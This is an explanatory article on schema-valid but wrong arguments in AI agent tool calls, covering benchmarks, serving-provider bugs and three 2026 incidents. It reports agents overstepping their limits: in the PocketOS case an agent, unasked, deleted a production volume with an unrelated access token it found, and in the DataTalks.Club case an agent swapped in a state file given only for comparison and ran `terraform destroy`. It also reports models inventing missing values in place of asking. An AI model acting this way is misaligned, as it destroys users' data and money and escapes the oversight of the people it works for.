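# Wrong arguments in AI tool calls: what they cost and how to prevent them

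## What a tool call is and when a partly correct one is useless

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by operating other software, for example to look up records, edit files, book rooms or move money. Because a language model only produces text, it takes each of these actions through a tool call, a structured request to run an external function. The request consists of a tool name and arguments, which are the named values the function needs, such as an amount, a recipient or a file path.

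An agent can pick the right tool and still send it a wrong value. How much that matters depends on the task. A search with a slightly wrong date range may still return most of what the user wanted, but a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number may pay a stranger, even if every other value is correct.

### One refund from start to finish

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer complaints. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund of the lamp's price, which was $50 of a $180 order. The agent has a tool named `issue_refund`, which takes five arguments: the customer, the order, the amount, the currency and the destination account.

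The harness, meaning the software around the model, first shows the model which tools exist. Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of its arguments, their types and which of them a call must include. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the format for one open standard that connects models to tools. The model receives the schema as text, next to the customer's complaint, and writes a call:

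```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "customer": "C-2048",
    "order": "A-7731",
    "amount": 5000,
    "currency": "USD",
    "destination_account": "ACC-9120"
  }
}
```

The amount is 5000 because the tool takes amounts in cents. Real payment services do this too. For example, Stripe's *Create a refund* takes an integer in the currency's smallest unit.

No money has moved yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The harness reads the JSON and passes the five values to the shop's payment code. That code changes the state, which is the data outside the model (here an account balance and a refund record). The harness then returns an observation to the model, perhaps a refund number and the word "succeeded". OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop, which can repeat as many times as the task needs.

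The observation is the only information the model gets about what its call did. It is not shown the payment code or the call as executed, which is not always the call it wrote. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) found that all ten harnesses tested altered some shell commands on the way to execution, often with no error.

### Three kinds of wrong argument

A *malformed* argument is text that the harness cannot parse. A quotation mark is missing, say, and there is no amount to extract.

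A *schema-invalid* argument parses but breaks the schema, as when the amount is the word "fifty" or the currency is missing. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers and receives "two".

A *schema-valid wrong argument* passes every format and type check but is not the value the task needs. If the model writes 50 instead of 5000 for an amount in cents, the argument passes because the schema requires an integer, but the customer gets fifty cents instead of fifty dollars.

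Malformed and schema-invalid arguments are mostly a nuisance, because they fail with an error message before the payment code does anything. The Model Context Protocol has one channel for requests whose structure is broken and another for problems such as a date in the wrong format, where the message goes to the model so that it can correct the value and retry. Vendors can also prevent most of these errors through constrained decoding, which stops the model from generating any token (a chunk of text) that would break the schema. Anthropic writes that with this switched on, the booking tool always receives the number 2, which slightly overstates the guarantee. Constrained decoding ensures that the tool receives an integer, but the model still determines whether that integer is 2 or 3.

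No such barrier stops a wrong value that fits the schema, because the value is wrong only in light of the customer's complaint, which the schema doesn't contain. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), which sorted 1,268 reports of bugs in agent software, makes the same distinction. It reserves "argument bug" for calls that break a function's signature and puts permitted but logically wrong values in a different category. The reports concern programmers' mistakes rather than models', but the distinction applies to both. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) deliberately corrupted calls in an experiment, and its substitutions show how ordinary such values look: Manchester for London, another patient's identifier, a related drug, and a date 180 days off.

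*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how often wrong values get through without an error by altering values in calls to live commercial services from 27 vendors. When the schema stated a rule in a form that software can check, values that broke it returned an error in 111 of 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in the descriptive text, 44 of 61 such values failed silently. On one people-search service, the job level "vp" returned 28,417 records and "vice_president" returned none, both with a success code. The failure was worse when a company-size range had a hyphen instead of a comma, because the service dropped the filter and returned 160,884 records, most of them outside the range.

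The services in that study were all read-only, and it was written by people affiliated with the company whose gateway carried the calls. The gateway's own validator also raised 110 of the 111 honest errors, though this supports the study's explanation, since a validator can enforce only what is in the schema. Only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions had any constraint that software could check, so for most arguments "schema-valid" means little more than "of the right type".

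Some services enforce business rules in addition to the schema. Stripe will not refund more than the unrefunded part of a charge, so in the lamp case it would reject a mistaken amount of 500000 but accept 18000, the price of the whole order. Other services do not fully enforce even the schema. When Li and colleagues sent five services a parameter that their schemas did not declare, four ignored it and returned normal results.

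*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's output can almost always fit a schema and still often contain wrong values. It tested models on extracting facts from documents into a fixed schema. GPT-5.4, since overtaken by newer OpenAI models, produced schema-valid output 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the individual values were correct and only 46.9% of responses were entirely correct. These figures can't be used as an error rate for refunds, because the task was data extraction with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the marking was strict ("United States" in place of "American" scored zero).

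### Arguments that the call does not state

The refund call has five explicit arguments. It also has implicit arguments, which are values it depends on but doesn't contain. One is the credential that the harness sends with the call, which determines whose money moves. On Stripe, the destination is also implicit because, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, refunds can go only to the original payment method.

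Leaving out an argument is especially risky when the tool has a default, because the call can succeed and do something the user didn't intend. Stripe's amount is optional, and a refund request without one returns the whole payment. An agent that left out the amount in the lamp case would pay out 180 dollars and get no error. *BioTool* (2026), a dataset of calls to biomedical databases, has a similar case in which a query about related genes omits the species and the service returns data for an organism the user did not mean.

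Coding agents constantly depend on implicit arguments. A command to run one named test is correct only if the test exists in the specified file, the testing program is installed and the language version is compatible. *StateMirror* (2026), a checker for coding agents, turns such assumptions into explicit conditions and verifies them before the command runs.

Tool designers can choose whether the model or the code supplies a value, and current advice supports both choices. OpenAI tells developers not to make the model fill in values their code already has. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, the tool should be `submit_refund()` with no order argument, and the code should supply the order number. The Model Context Protocol has no sessions, so a server that keeps a shopping basket has to return a basket number, which the model must copy into every later call. This gives the model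 one more value to get wrong, but a person or a program can see and check it. A reasonable rule is to have the code supply a value when it is certain to have the right one, and to make the value an explicit argument when it depends on the conversation.

### Reads, writes and what can be undone

A read returns data without changing the system's state, while a write changes it. *SREGym* (2026), a test for agents that repair clusters of servers, classifies commands in `kubectl`, the command-line tool for managing such clusters, as reads (`get`, `logs` and `describe`) or writes (`patch`, `delete`, `apply` and `scale`). A read with a wrong argument gives the agent wrong information, which it may go on to use, whereas a write with a wrong argument has already changed the system.

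A tool's name does not always show whether a call will only read data or change it. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a database tool that can read data, delete rows or drop an entire dataset, depending on its query argument. Servers can attach hints about how their tools behave, and a tool without hints counts by default as a write that may be destructive and is unsafe to repeat. Repeating a refund call, for example, may pay the customer twice. But the hints enforce nothing, and a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

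Writes differ in whether they can be undone. Agents need a finer test than the one in classical planning theory, which, as *POLAR* (2026) recounts, counts an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates writes with an exact inverse (create a file, delete it) from those that a compensating action can make acceptable (cancel a ticket and pay the fee) and those that nothing can repair, such as a settled payment. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), exact restoration requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

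The two schemes classify a sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because the recipient has read it. Each seems right for some emails, since a correction fixes a wrong meeting time but doesn't help if a medical record went to the wrong person.

How easily a mistaken refund can be corrected also depends on which argument was wrong. If the agent sent 50 cents instead of 50 dollars, a second call for the remaining $49.50 fixes it. If it sent the 50 dollars to a stranger's account, the shop needs the stranger or the bank to help recover the money.

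### When four right arguments out of five are worth nothing

In divisible work, the value of the result is roughly the sum *v*₁*r*₁ + *v*₂*r*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*rₙ*, where each *r* is 1 if the result meets a requirement and 0 if not, and each *v* is the value of meeting that requirement. A five-point summary with one bad point is still useful. If two of ten search results are irrelevant, the reader can skip them.

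In all-or-nothing work an "and" joins the requirements, and the value behaves like a product, *v* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *rₙ*. One zero wipes out the rest. The refund has to go to this customer *and* for this order *and* in this amount, and so on through all five. Here is what a single schema-valid slip does in each position:

| Argument | Right value | Wrong value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | C-2048 | C-2084 | The refund appears in someone else's record |
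| Order | A-7731 | A-7713 | The lamp's order still looks unrefunded |
| Amount | 5000 | 50 | The customer receives fifty cents |
| Currency | USD | JPY | The customer receives 5,000 yen |
| Destination account | ACC-9120 | ACC-9102 | A stranger receives 50 dollars |

A careful payment system would reject some of these, such as an order that does not belong to the customer. When it doesn't, even the product scores the call too high. If the destination account is wrong, the customer gets nothing, the shop loses 50 dollars, and the record is marked "succeeded", so the next employee to look will assume the case is closed. It would have been better to make no call, or a malformed one that the system would have rejected. A scoring rule that gives this call 0.8 measures how similar it is to the right call rather than how useful it is.

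Partly correct work is still useful mostly when whoever receives it can see the parts separately and easily discard the bad one. A person reading search results does this without thinking, but payment code acts on the five values together.

Whether a partly correct call is useful depends on the task, even when the tool is the same. A partly correct search can still help a person who reads the results, but if an agent copies an account number from the top result into a payment, that result has to be the right one. Some arguments also tolerate more error than others. If a refund is 49 dollars instead of 50, the customer has most of the money, and a second call can refund the missing dollar. A typo in an optional note does no harm. Identifiers must be exact, because an almost correct account number doesn't identify the right account.

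In payments, one wrong argument often makes the whole call useless. If an agent pays a supplier's invoice with the right amount on the right day, but to an account the supplier closed last year, the invoice is still unpaid. In a clinical order, the drug, dose, route and timing can all be correct while the patient identifier belongs to another patient. That patient then gets a drug that no doctor prescribed for them, and the intended patient goes without. In infrastructure, the wrong value is often implicit. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to clear out a test database. The agent issues `kubectl delete` with the right resource type and name, but the current configuration points to the production cluster, where a database of the same name holds the customers' data.

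## Where wrong argument values come from

In the last example, the wrong value, the production database, came from a configuration that neither the engineer nor the model had checked. Most wrong values have more ordinary sources, and the lamp refund can illustrate nearly all of these sources.

### The request leaves a value out

Suppose the customer has bought the same lamp twice, on orders A-7731 and A-7802, and writes only that "the lamp" arrived broken. The schema requires an order number, so the model has to find out which lamp broke, ask, or pick one. If it picks, the call might begin like this:

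`issue_refund(customer="C-2048", order="A-7802", amount=5000, …)`

When a model guesses an order number, nothing in the call shows that it is a guess. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, reports that models tended to invent plausible values for missing arguments instead of asking in NoisyToolBench, a 2024 test with ambiguous instructions. The suggested cause is that models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and a value presumably follows a field name far more often than a question does. This explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture about models from 2024.

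Newer models still do worse when users give information sparingly. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one language model played the customer, and a second rewrote the customer's manner of speaking over several rounds to make the agent fail while keeping the task solvable. GPT-5.4's average score fell on all 12 sets of tasks, by 5.8 to 33.7 points. On telecoms support, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 69.8% to 44.4% and GLM-5.2 from 95.1% to 69.8%. People who checked 150 of the failures judged the task still valid in 148, and found a mistake by the agent in 143 of those.

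When information was sparse, agents often trusted what the user reported without verifying it. In the lamp case, the customer might remember paying $60, and an agent that doesn't look up the price will write `amount=6000`, which is still under Stripe's cap. The scores cover whole tasks rather than single arguments, though. The search was also designed to pick the most difficult customers, so a typical drop is probably smaller.

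Older models, at least, may also make a guess that they would identify as dangerous if asked. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. The models recognised the risk in over 98% of cases when asked in the abstract whether an action was risky, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking what they were. But when they acted as agents in the same situations, none took a fully safe next step more than 26% of the time. The cases came from runs in which agents had already done something risky, so the 26% figure does not apply to ordinary work, but a lack of knowledge about the risks would not easily explain the gap.

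### The model has the right value and uses another

An agent handling the lamp complaint might read order A-7731 and then, to check the customer's history, an older order with a different bank account. Both orders are now in the model's context. If the model copies the destination account from the older order, the account number is real, belongs to the right customer and has the right format, but the account may have been closed for a year.

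*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) introduces FuncBenchGen, a framework that isolates this kind of mistake. The model receives a few known numbers, a target number to find, and a set of functions with meaningless names such as `func_yep`. Some functions need the outputs of others, and the model must work out the call order from the types in the schemas. A function returns the correct number only if every input is exactly right. Otherwise it returns a random number and no error message.

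Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models on tasks that needed 5, 10 or 20 functions, and added as many as 40 irrelevant ones. GPT-5 did best, solving 72.5% of tasks that needed 5 functions, 38.2% of those that needed 10 and 15.0% of those that needed 20. GPT-4.1 fell from 12.0% to 0.2%. Irrelevant functions lowered performance most when they shared types with the relevant ones, as the two bank accounts do.

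The framework generates the tasks, so it has the correct value of every variable and can sort faulty calls automatically. It checks, in order, whether the function exists, the number of inputs is right, the model has already obtained the value it needs, and the value is correct.

| Type of failure | Share of GPT-5's faulty calls | Range across seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Function not found | 0.0% | 0.0–2.4% |
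| Wrong number of inputs | 0.0% | 0.0–0.9% |
| Value not yet known | 79.6% | 66.8–81.3% |
| Incorrect value | 20.4% | 17.9–33.2% |

"Value not yet known" means that the model filled an argument before it had called the function that would supply the value. This is like the guessed order number, except that the model could have obtained the value with another call. In one run, GPT-5 never called two functions it needed and called the target function with numbers from unrelated ones. In an example of "incorrect value", which is more like the bank account case, GPT-5 had obtained the output of `func_hoj` in its fifth call, but in its ninth it instead used the output of `func_pbb`, an irrelevant function it had called in between. The other inputs were correct.

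Maekawa and colleagues also tested a remedy in which each function returned, along with its own output, a list of every value the model had obtained so far, including wrong ones. The list added no new information, but GPT-5's success rate on tasks that needed five functions rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or got slightly worse. So a good part of GPT-5's trouble was keeping track of values it already had. A shop could apply the same fix by having each tool repeat the current order number, price and account in its output.

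It is less clear how much of this carries over to ordinary tools. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) found the opposite pattern, with substantially fewer errors in values passed between calls than in values taken from the user's request. One possible reason is that FuncBenchGen's random names don't show what a field contains, whereas a field called `order_id` is hard to confuse with a bank account.

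### Calculations and changed state

The models in FuncBenchGen only had to copy numbers, but many real arguments require a calculation first. If the customer bought the lamp with a 10% voucher, the right refund is 4500 cents. An agent might forget the discount and write the list price, `amount=5000`, or apply the voucher twice and write 4050. Both wrong amounts are valid integers below the refund limit.

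A value can also go out of date between the time the model reads it and the time it uses it. Suppose the agent reads that the shop has refunded nothing on the lamp. While the agent is writing to the customer, an employee refunds $20. The agent then sends `amount=5000`, and the customer gets back $70 for a $50 lamp. The agent would have had to read the order again to see the change.

The user can also change the state by revising the request. If a customer asks for a refund, then a replacement, then a refund to a different card, the conversation contains three sets of values, and only the last is current. Xie and colleagues found that incomplete tracking of such changing requests was one of the recurring weaknesses behind the failures they analysed. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a similar pattern on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls, where models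 choose a function fairly well within a single turn but do substantially worse when they must track state over several turns.

### Units, dates and identifiers

Some values are correct in the user's terms but wrong in the tool's. The refund of 50 cents was a case of this, and dates are another. Suppose a customer in Los Angeles writes at 8 p.m. on 3 March that a courier can collect the broken lamp tomorrow. The agent's server keeps Coordinated Universal Time, in which it is already 4 March. The model adds a day to the server's date:

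`schedule_pickup(order="A-7731", date="2026-03-05")`

The courier arrives a day late. The model did the arithmetic correctly, and the schema accepts any date.

A model can often notice that a $5,000 refund for a lamp is odd, but a wrong identifier can look as plausible as the right one, as with A-7713 and A-7731. Speech makes identifiers and numbers harder to get right, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike and a customer may read out an order number only once. *From Text to Voice* (2026) found that models given spoken requests often kept the overall structure of the call but failed to recognise the exact content of the arguments.

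### Vague descriptions and what Agent Seer measured

In one set of agent tools for Git, a program that tracks versions of code, seven tools take an ambiguous argument named `ref`. In `log` it is the version to start listing from, in `diff` the version to compare against, and in `show` the object to display. A model that has just written `log(ref="v2.0")` can easily reuse the value in `diff(ref="v2.0")`, where it means something else.

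The example comes from *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026), an Apple study of a system that generates tests for agents. The system gives Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the Model Context Protocol description of a set of tools and has it write scenarios, each with a user's request and the calls that should fulfil it. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades those calls. It graded the arguments as perfect in 42% of 391 records, partly correct in 57% and worthless in 1%. These grades apply to the test's expected calls, which a model wrote. No agent ran any tool, and there was no independent set of right answers, so 57% is not the rate at which working agents send wrong arguments.

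Wrong values were the main problem in 223 records, against 31 for wrong types and 11 for wrong argument names. These counts don't separate the kinds of error cleanly, because under the grader's instructions a wrong value also lowered the grades for type, format and relevance, and a wrong name lowered the grade for the value to zero. Some records were evidently counted more than once, since the counts for all six kinds of error add up to 360 but only about 227 records had imperfect arguments. Still, when a model from a different company (Alibaba's Qwen3.5) graded the same records, wrong values again led by four or five to one.

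The difficulty grew with the number of arguments. The Git tools average 11.2 arguments, 95% of them optional, and their mean argument score was 0.780. A set of file tools averaging 1.8 arguments scored 0.894. Across all 222 tools used in the scenarios, those with more arguments also tended to have lower overall scores, but the correlation was weak (−0.29).

Some optional arguments were simply missing. In scenarios for the data store Redis, the generating model often wrote the correct key and value but no expiry time, even when the scenario implied one:

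`set(key="login-code:C-2048", value="719305")`

A login code that should last ten minutes now lasts until somebody deletes it. A grader that compared only tool names would have marked the call as correct.

Even a clear description helps only if it reaches the model intact. If a harness shortens descriptions to save space and cuts the words "in cents", the model sees only an integer named `amount` and is likely to enter 50 for $50. Sorting a tool's arguments alphabetically before they reach the model is a subtler change. The Chinese AI company MiniMax checks whether the providers that run its models do this, and warns that reordering can hurt performance on complex nested schemas.

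### The same model from different providers

When a developer releases a model's weights, many companies can run it and sell access. Each provider's software turns the schemas and the conversation into a prompt, runs the model, and parses the resulting text into a tool call. Bugs in this software can look like model errors.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had so many complaints about tool calls that it began testing providers. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each one 4,000 requests and takes two measurements. One is how closely the provider's copy of the model agrees with Moonshot's own about when to call a tool. The other is the share of calls that fit the schema, which varied widely in the latest published comparison, from 15 November 2025:

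| Provider or serving software | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2 0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 98.96% | 99.77% |
| DeepInfra | 86.91% | 100% |
| SGLang | 95.52% | 73.13% |
| vLLM | 87.22% | 76.00% |
| Together | 84.63% | 71.96% |

A high rate of calls that fit the schema doesn't guarantee a faithful copy of the model. Groq's calls for K2 0905 all fitted the schema, but its agreement with Moonshot about when to call a tool was 69.5%, well under the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable. Neither figure measures whether the argument values are right.

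vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives the history behind the vLLM row. It recounts an attempt to match Moonshot's results using vLLM, which is open-source software for running models. The first run produced 218 successful calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. The main cause was that vLLM silently dropped a setting that adds the marker opening the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, whose literal text then appeared in the prompt. Its parser discarded valid calls with the label `search:2` because it required labels such as `functions.search:2`.

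After the repairs, successful calls rose to 1,007, but another 318 failed the schema check. Sometimes the model called a tool that wasn't available in the current request, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with constrained decoding.

Nearly all of those failures are visible, but serving software may also affect the values themselves. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that Ollama, a popular program for running models, adds an extra start-of-text token to prompts even when the user has told it not to change them. Without the extra token, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.34 points higher on a test of school mathematics. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running the same OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120B, and found that their scores on a mathematics competition differed by up to 9.5 points. Neither study measured tool arguments,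 but a model that is worse at mathematics with one provider will presumably also make more mistakes when calculating refunds there.

The gaps are sometimes small. In MiniMax's February 2026 comparison for its M2.5 model, four outside providers produced valid calls 96.2% to 98.7% of the time, close to MiniMax's own 97.3%. A month earlier, one provider of the previous model had reached only 84.6%. Moonshot AI has since replaced its test with a broader one, which it describes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. In that announcement, Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of providers but gives scores only for its own service.

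### What stronger models still get wrong

As models improve, schema errors should disappear before wrong values do. Argument names, types and required fields are the same for every customer, so a model can learn to copy them from the schema, but a value such as an order number differs from one customer to the next and may exist only in a database the model hasn't searched. Wrong values should therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors, even as their number falls.

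Several results from 2026 fit this. The clearest is probably from GPT-5.4's extraction results, where nearly every output matched the schema but a fifth of the values were wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found that wrong types and invented arguments were consistently among the less frequent errors. In MiniMax's tests of its own service, 99.76% of M2.7's calls in May and 98.93% of M3's in June matched the schema.

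But strong models do not always get the schema right. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which tests agents on unfamiliar tools, found that GPT-5 left out required arguments 8.7 times per task at one middle difficulty level. GPT-5 was also the only model that regularly wrote calls in the wrong format. In FuncBenchGen the same model made almost no such errors, so the tools evidently matter as much as the model.

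Open models vary even more. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that most of the models it tested consistently produced wrong types as well as wrong values. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), incorrect arguments made up 51.5% of argument errors for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, but 17.2% for Hammer2.1-7B. Missing arguments made up 64.3% of Hammer2.1-7B's errors.

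The expectation therefore holds reasonably well for strong models with simple schemas and a careful provider. It holds less well for long or unfamiliar schemas, and there is little evidence on the newest models.

It also concerns only arguments, and choosing the wrong tool can be a bigger problem than giving the right tool wrong arguments. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Grok-4's rate of wrong tool names was 24.07%. *ToolWeaver* (2026) attributes between 71% and 95% of its failures to the wrong tool and at most about 20% to wrong arguments. However, its counting method favours that result: it records only the first error in each run, checks the tool before the arguments, and counts arguments as wrong only if the call fails to parse, lacks a field or crashes. It would not count a refund for the wrong lamp if the payment went through.

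## What happened when three wrong calls were executed

Between February and April 2026, three agents made calls that were valid in form but contained wrong values, and the receiving systems executed them. One agent gave away its wallet's entire holding of a cryptocurrency, and the other two deleted production databases. People directly involved in each incident published accounts detailed enough to trace the wrong values to their sources.

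### Lobstar Wilde: a balance mistaken for a purchase

Lobstar Wilde was an experimental agent with its own X account and a wallet holding $50,000 of the cryptocurrency SOL. Its maker, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, wrote about it under the name pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Soon after the launch, strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. When someone on X begged for money, the agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token, sending it to them and posting a remark about it.

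On Sunday 22 February, Pash found that the agent had done nothing for over six hours. A message in its conversation history contained a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every new request. The harness, OpenClaw, normally shortens a long conversation by prompting the model to save important facts to disk and then summarise the conversation. But summarising also requires a successful request to the model, so Pash had to start a new session with an empty conversation.

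The agent's notes and personality files survived on disk, but it had never recorded the 52 million tokens in them. After Pash told it to read the old conversations, it resumed its habits, including the gifts to beggars, but still didn't know the state of the wallet. Pash writes that this knowledge existed only in the dead session. However, the agent had read that session's transcript, which may have included the balance.

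A user then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. By Pash's account, the agent did the following:

1. It bought about $300 worth of the token.
2. It checked its balance and saw 52 million tokens.
3. It took the whole balance to be the purchase.
4. It sent the whole balance to the user.

The number of tokens bought was the balance after the purchase minus the balance before it, but the agent had looked only at the balance after. At the market price that day, $300 would have bought roughly 36,000 tokens, so the amount was almost 1,500 times too large. The agent read a real balance correctly but used it as the number of tokens bought, much as the refund agent might copy a real account number from the wrong order.

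The blockchain accepted the transfer because the wallet owned the tokens and the recipient's address was valid, and evidently nothing limited the size of a gift.

How much the mistake cost depends on the price used. Pash puts it at about $450,000, while the agent wrote "a quarter million dollars" on X. These figures come from multiplying the number of tokens by a price that was changing quickly. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. The agent could hardly have got much more by selling all the tokens at once.

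None of the tokens came back. But the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, because the story prompted heavy trading in the token and each trade paid the wallet a fee. A shop that refunds the wrong customer can't expect that kind of income from publicity.

Some press reports give a different cause. HodlFM (2026) reported a theory from an X user called Branch that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but sent 52.439 million because it confused two tokens' decimal places. That would be an error of units, like the refund of 50 cents. Pash's explanation fits the facts better because it explains why the agent sent its entire holding. On the decimal theory, a thousand times the intended gift would have matched the balance only by coincidence. Pash could also read the agent's logs, although he doesn't quote the step at which it checked its balance.

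If Pash is right, the agent understood the user's request well enough and bought about the right amount. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, instead attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. Some people on X suspected a publicity stunt, but HodlFM found no confirmation of this.

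### DataTalks.Club: the right command with an old state file

Lobstar Wilde's wrong number was at least visible in the call. Four days later, another agent ran a command that contained no target at all:

`terraform destroy`

Terraform is a program for creating and deleting cloud infrastructure, such as servers, databases and networks. It records the real resources it manages in a state file. The state file is an implicit argument to `terraform destroy`, because it determines which resources the command deletes.

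The command deleted the infrastructure behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. Alexey Grigorev, who managed that infrastructure, describes the evening in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. He was moving another website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. His coding agent, Claude Code, had advised him to keep the two separate.

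At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Grigorev had the agent run Terraform on a new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create it again. He saw a surprisingly long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those.

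While the agent did this, Grigorev copied an archive of the Terraform folder, including the old state file, from the old computer. He wanted the agent to use it for comparison, but the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then reported that it could not finish deleting the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool, and that "destroying them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev because Terraform had created the duplicates, so he let the agent go ahead.

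The command ran with the older state file, so it removed the database, the private network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the application. It would presumably have removed only the duplicates if it had used the state file from earlier that evening.

AWS accepted the deletions because valid credentials allowed them, and Grigorev turned on deletion protection for the database only afterwards. Terraform normally lists what it will delete and asks for confirmation, but according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, which skips the confirmation. Grigorev was following the agent's work and had read its reason for using `terraform destroy`, but the command looks the same whichever state file is in place, so his supervision did not prevent the deletions.

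The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Its automatic backups were deleted too because, according to AWS support, the request had specified deleting everything. Support staff then found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The lasting cost was an increase of about 10% in his cloud bill, for the support plan he bought that night to get a faster answer.

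While he waited, Grigorev was planning how to rebuild the course then in progress, and he expected to lose the older ones permanently. The courses were recovered only because there was a copy that he hadn't known about and couldn't have restored himself.

Grigorev blames himself for the incident because he delegated commands that he should have reviewed and run himself. That seems fair, but by his account the agent also made two mistakes. It swapped in a state file that he had supplied only for comparison, and it replaced a list of specific deletions with a command that deletes everything on record.

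### PocketOS: a deletion meant for staging

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, its coding agent deleted the production database. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The hosting company, Railway, published its own a few days later (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Each had reason to blame the other, so the points they agree on are fairly reliable.

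The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it came across credentials that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. It looked for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway a request with a single argument:

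`volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`

The volume contained the production database, and by Crane's count the deletion took nine seconds.

How the identifier was wrong is not entirely clear. The agent may have mistaken the production volume's identifier for staging's. Or staging and production may have shared one volume, and the agent may have expected the deletion to affect only staging. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, inferred that the volume was shared, but neither Crane nor Railway says so.

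Railway's documentation makes that second mistake easy to understand. *Manage Volumes with the Public API* uses "volume instance" for a volume in a specific environment, which suggests that one volume can exist in several environments. But the delete call removes the volume itself and all its data, and the agent's request had no argument for the environment. If the volume was shared, the agent passed the right identifier for staging's storage but was wrong about what the call would delete.

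The agent also sent the request as a shell command, using the general-purpose program `curl`. The harness handled the argument as a line of text, and a schema that requires only text accepts both a deletion and a request for a list of files.

Early reports of PocketOS's losses are out of date. In his first post, Crane wrote that the company was running on a three-month-old backup and had lost every reservation made since that backup. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got in touch on the Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that both men say Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of that contact. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as "apparently in full".

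On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that used PocketOS, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane had good reason to think the backups were gone, because Railway's *Backups* warns, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway separately keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure.

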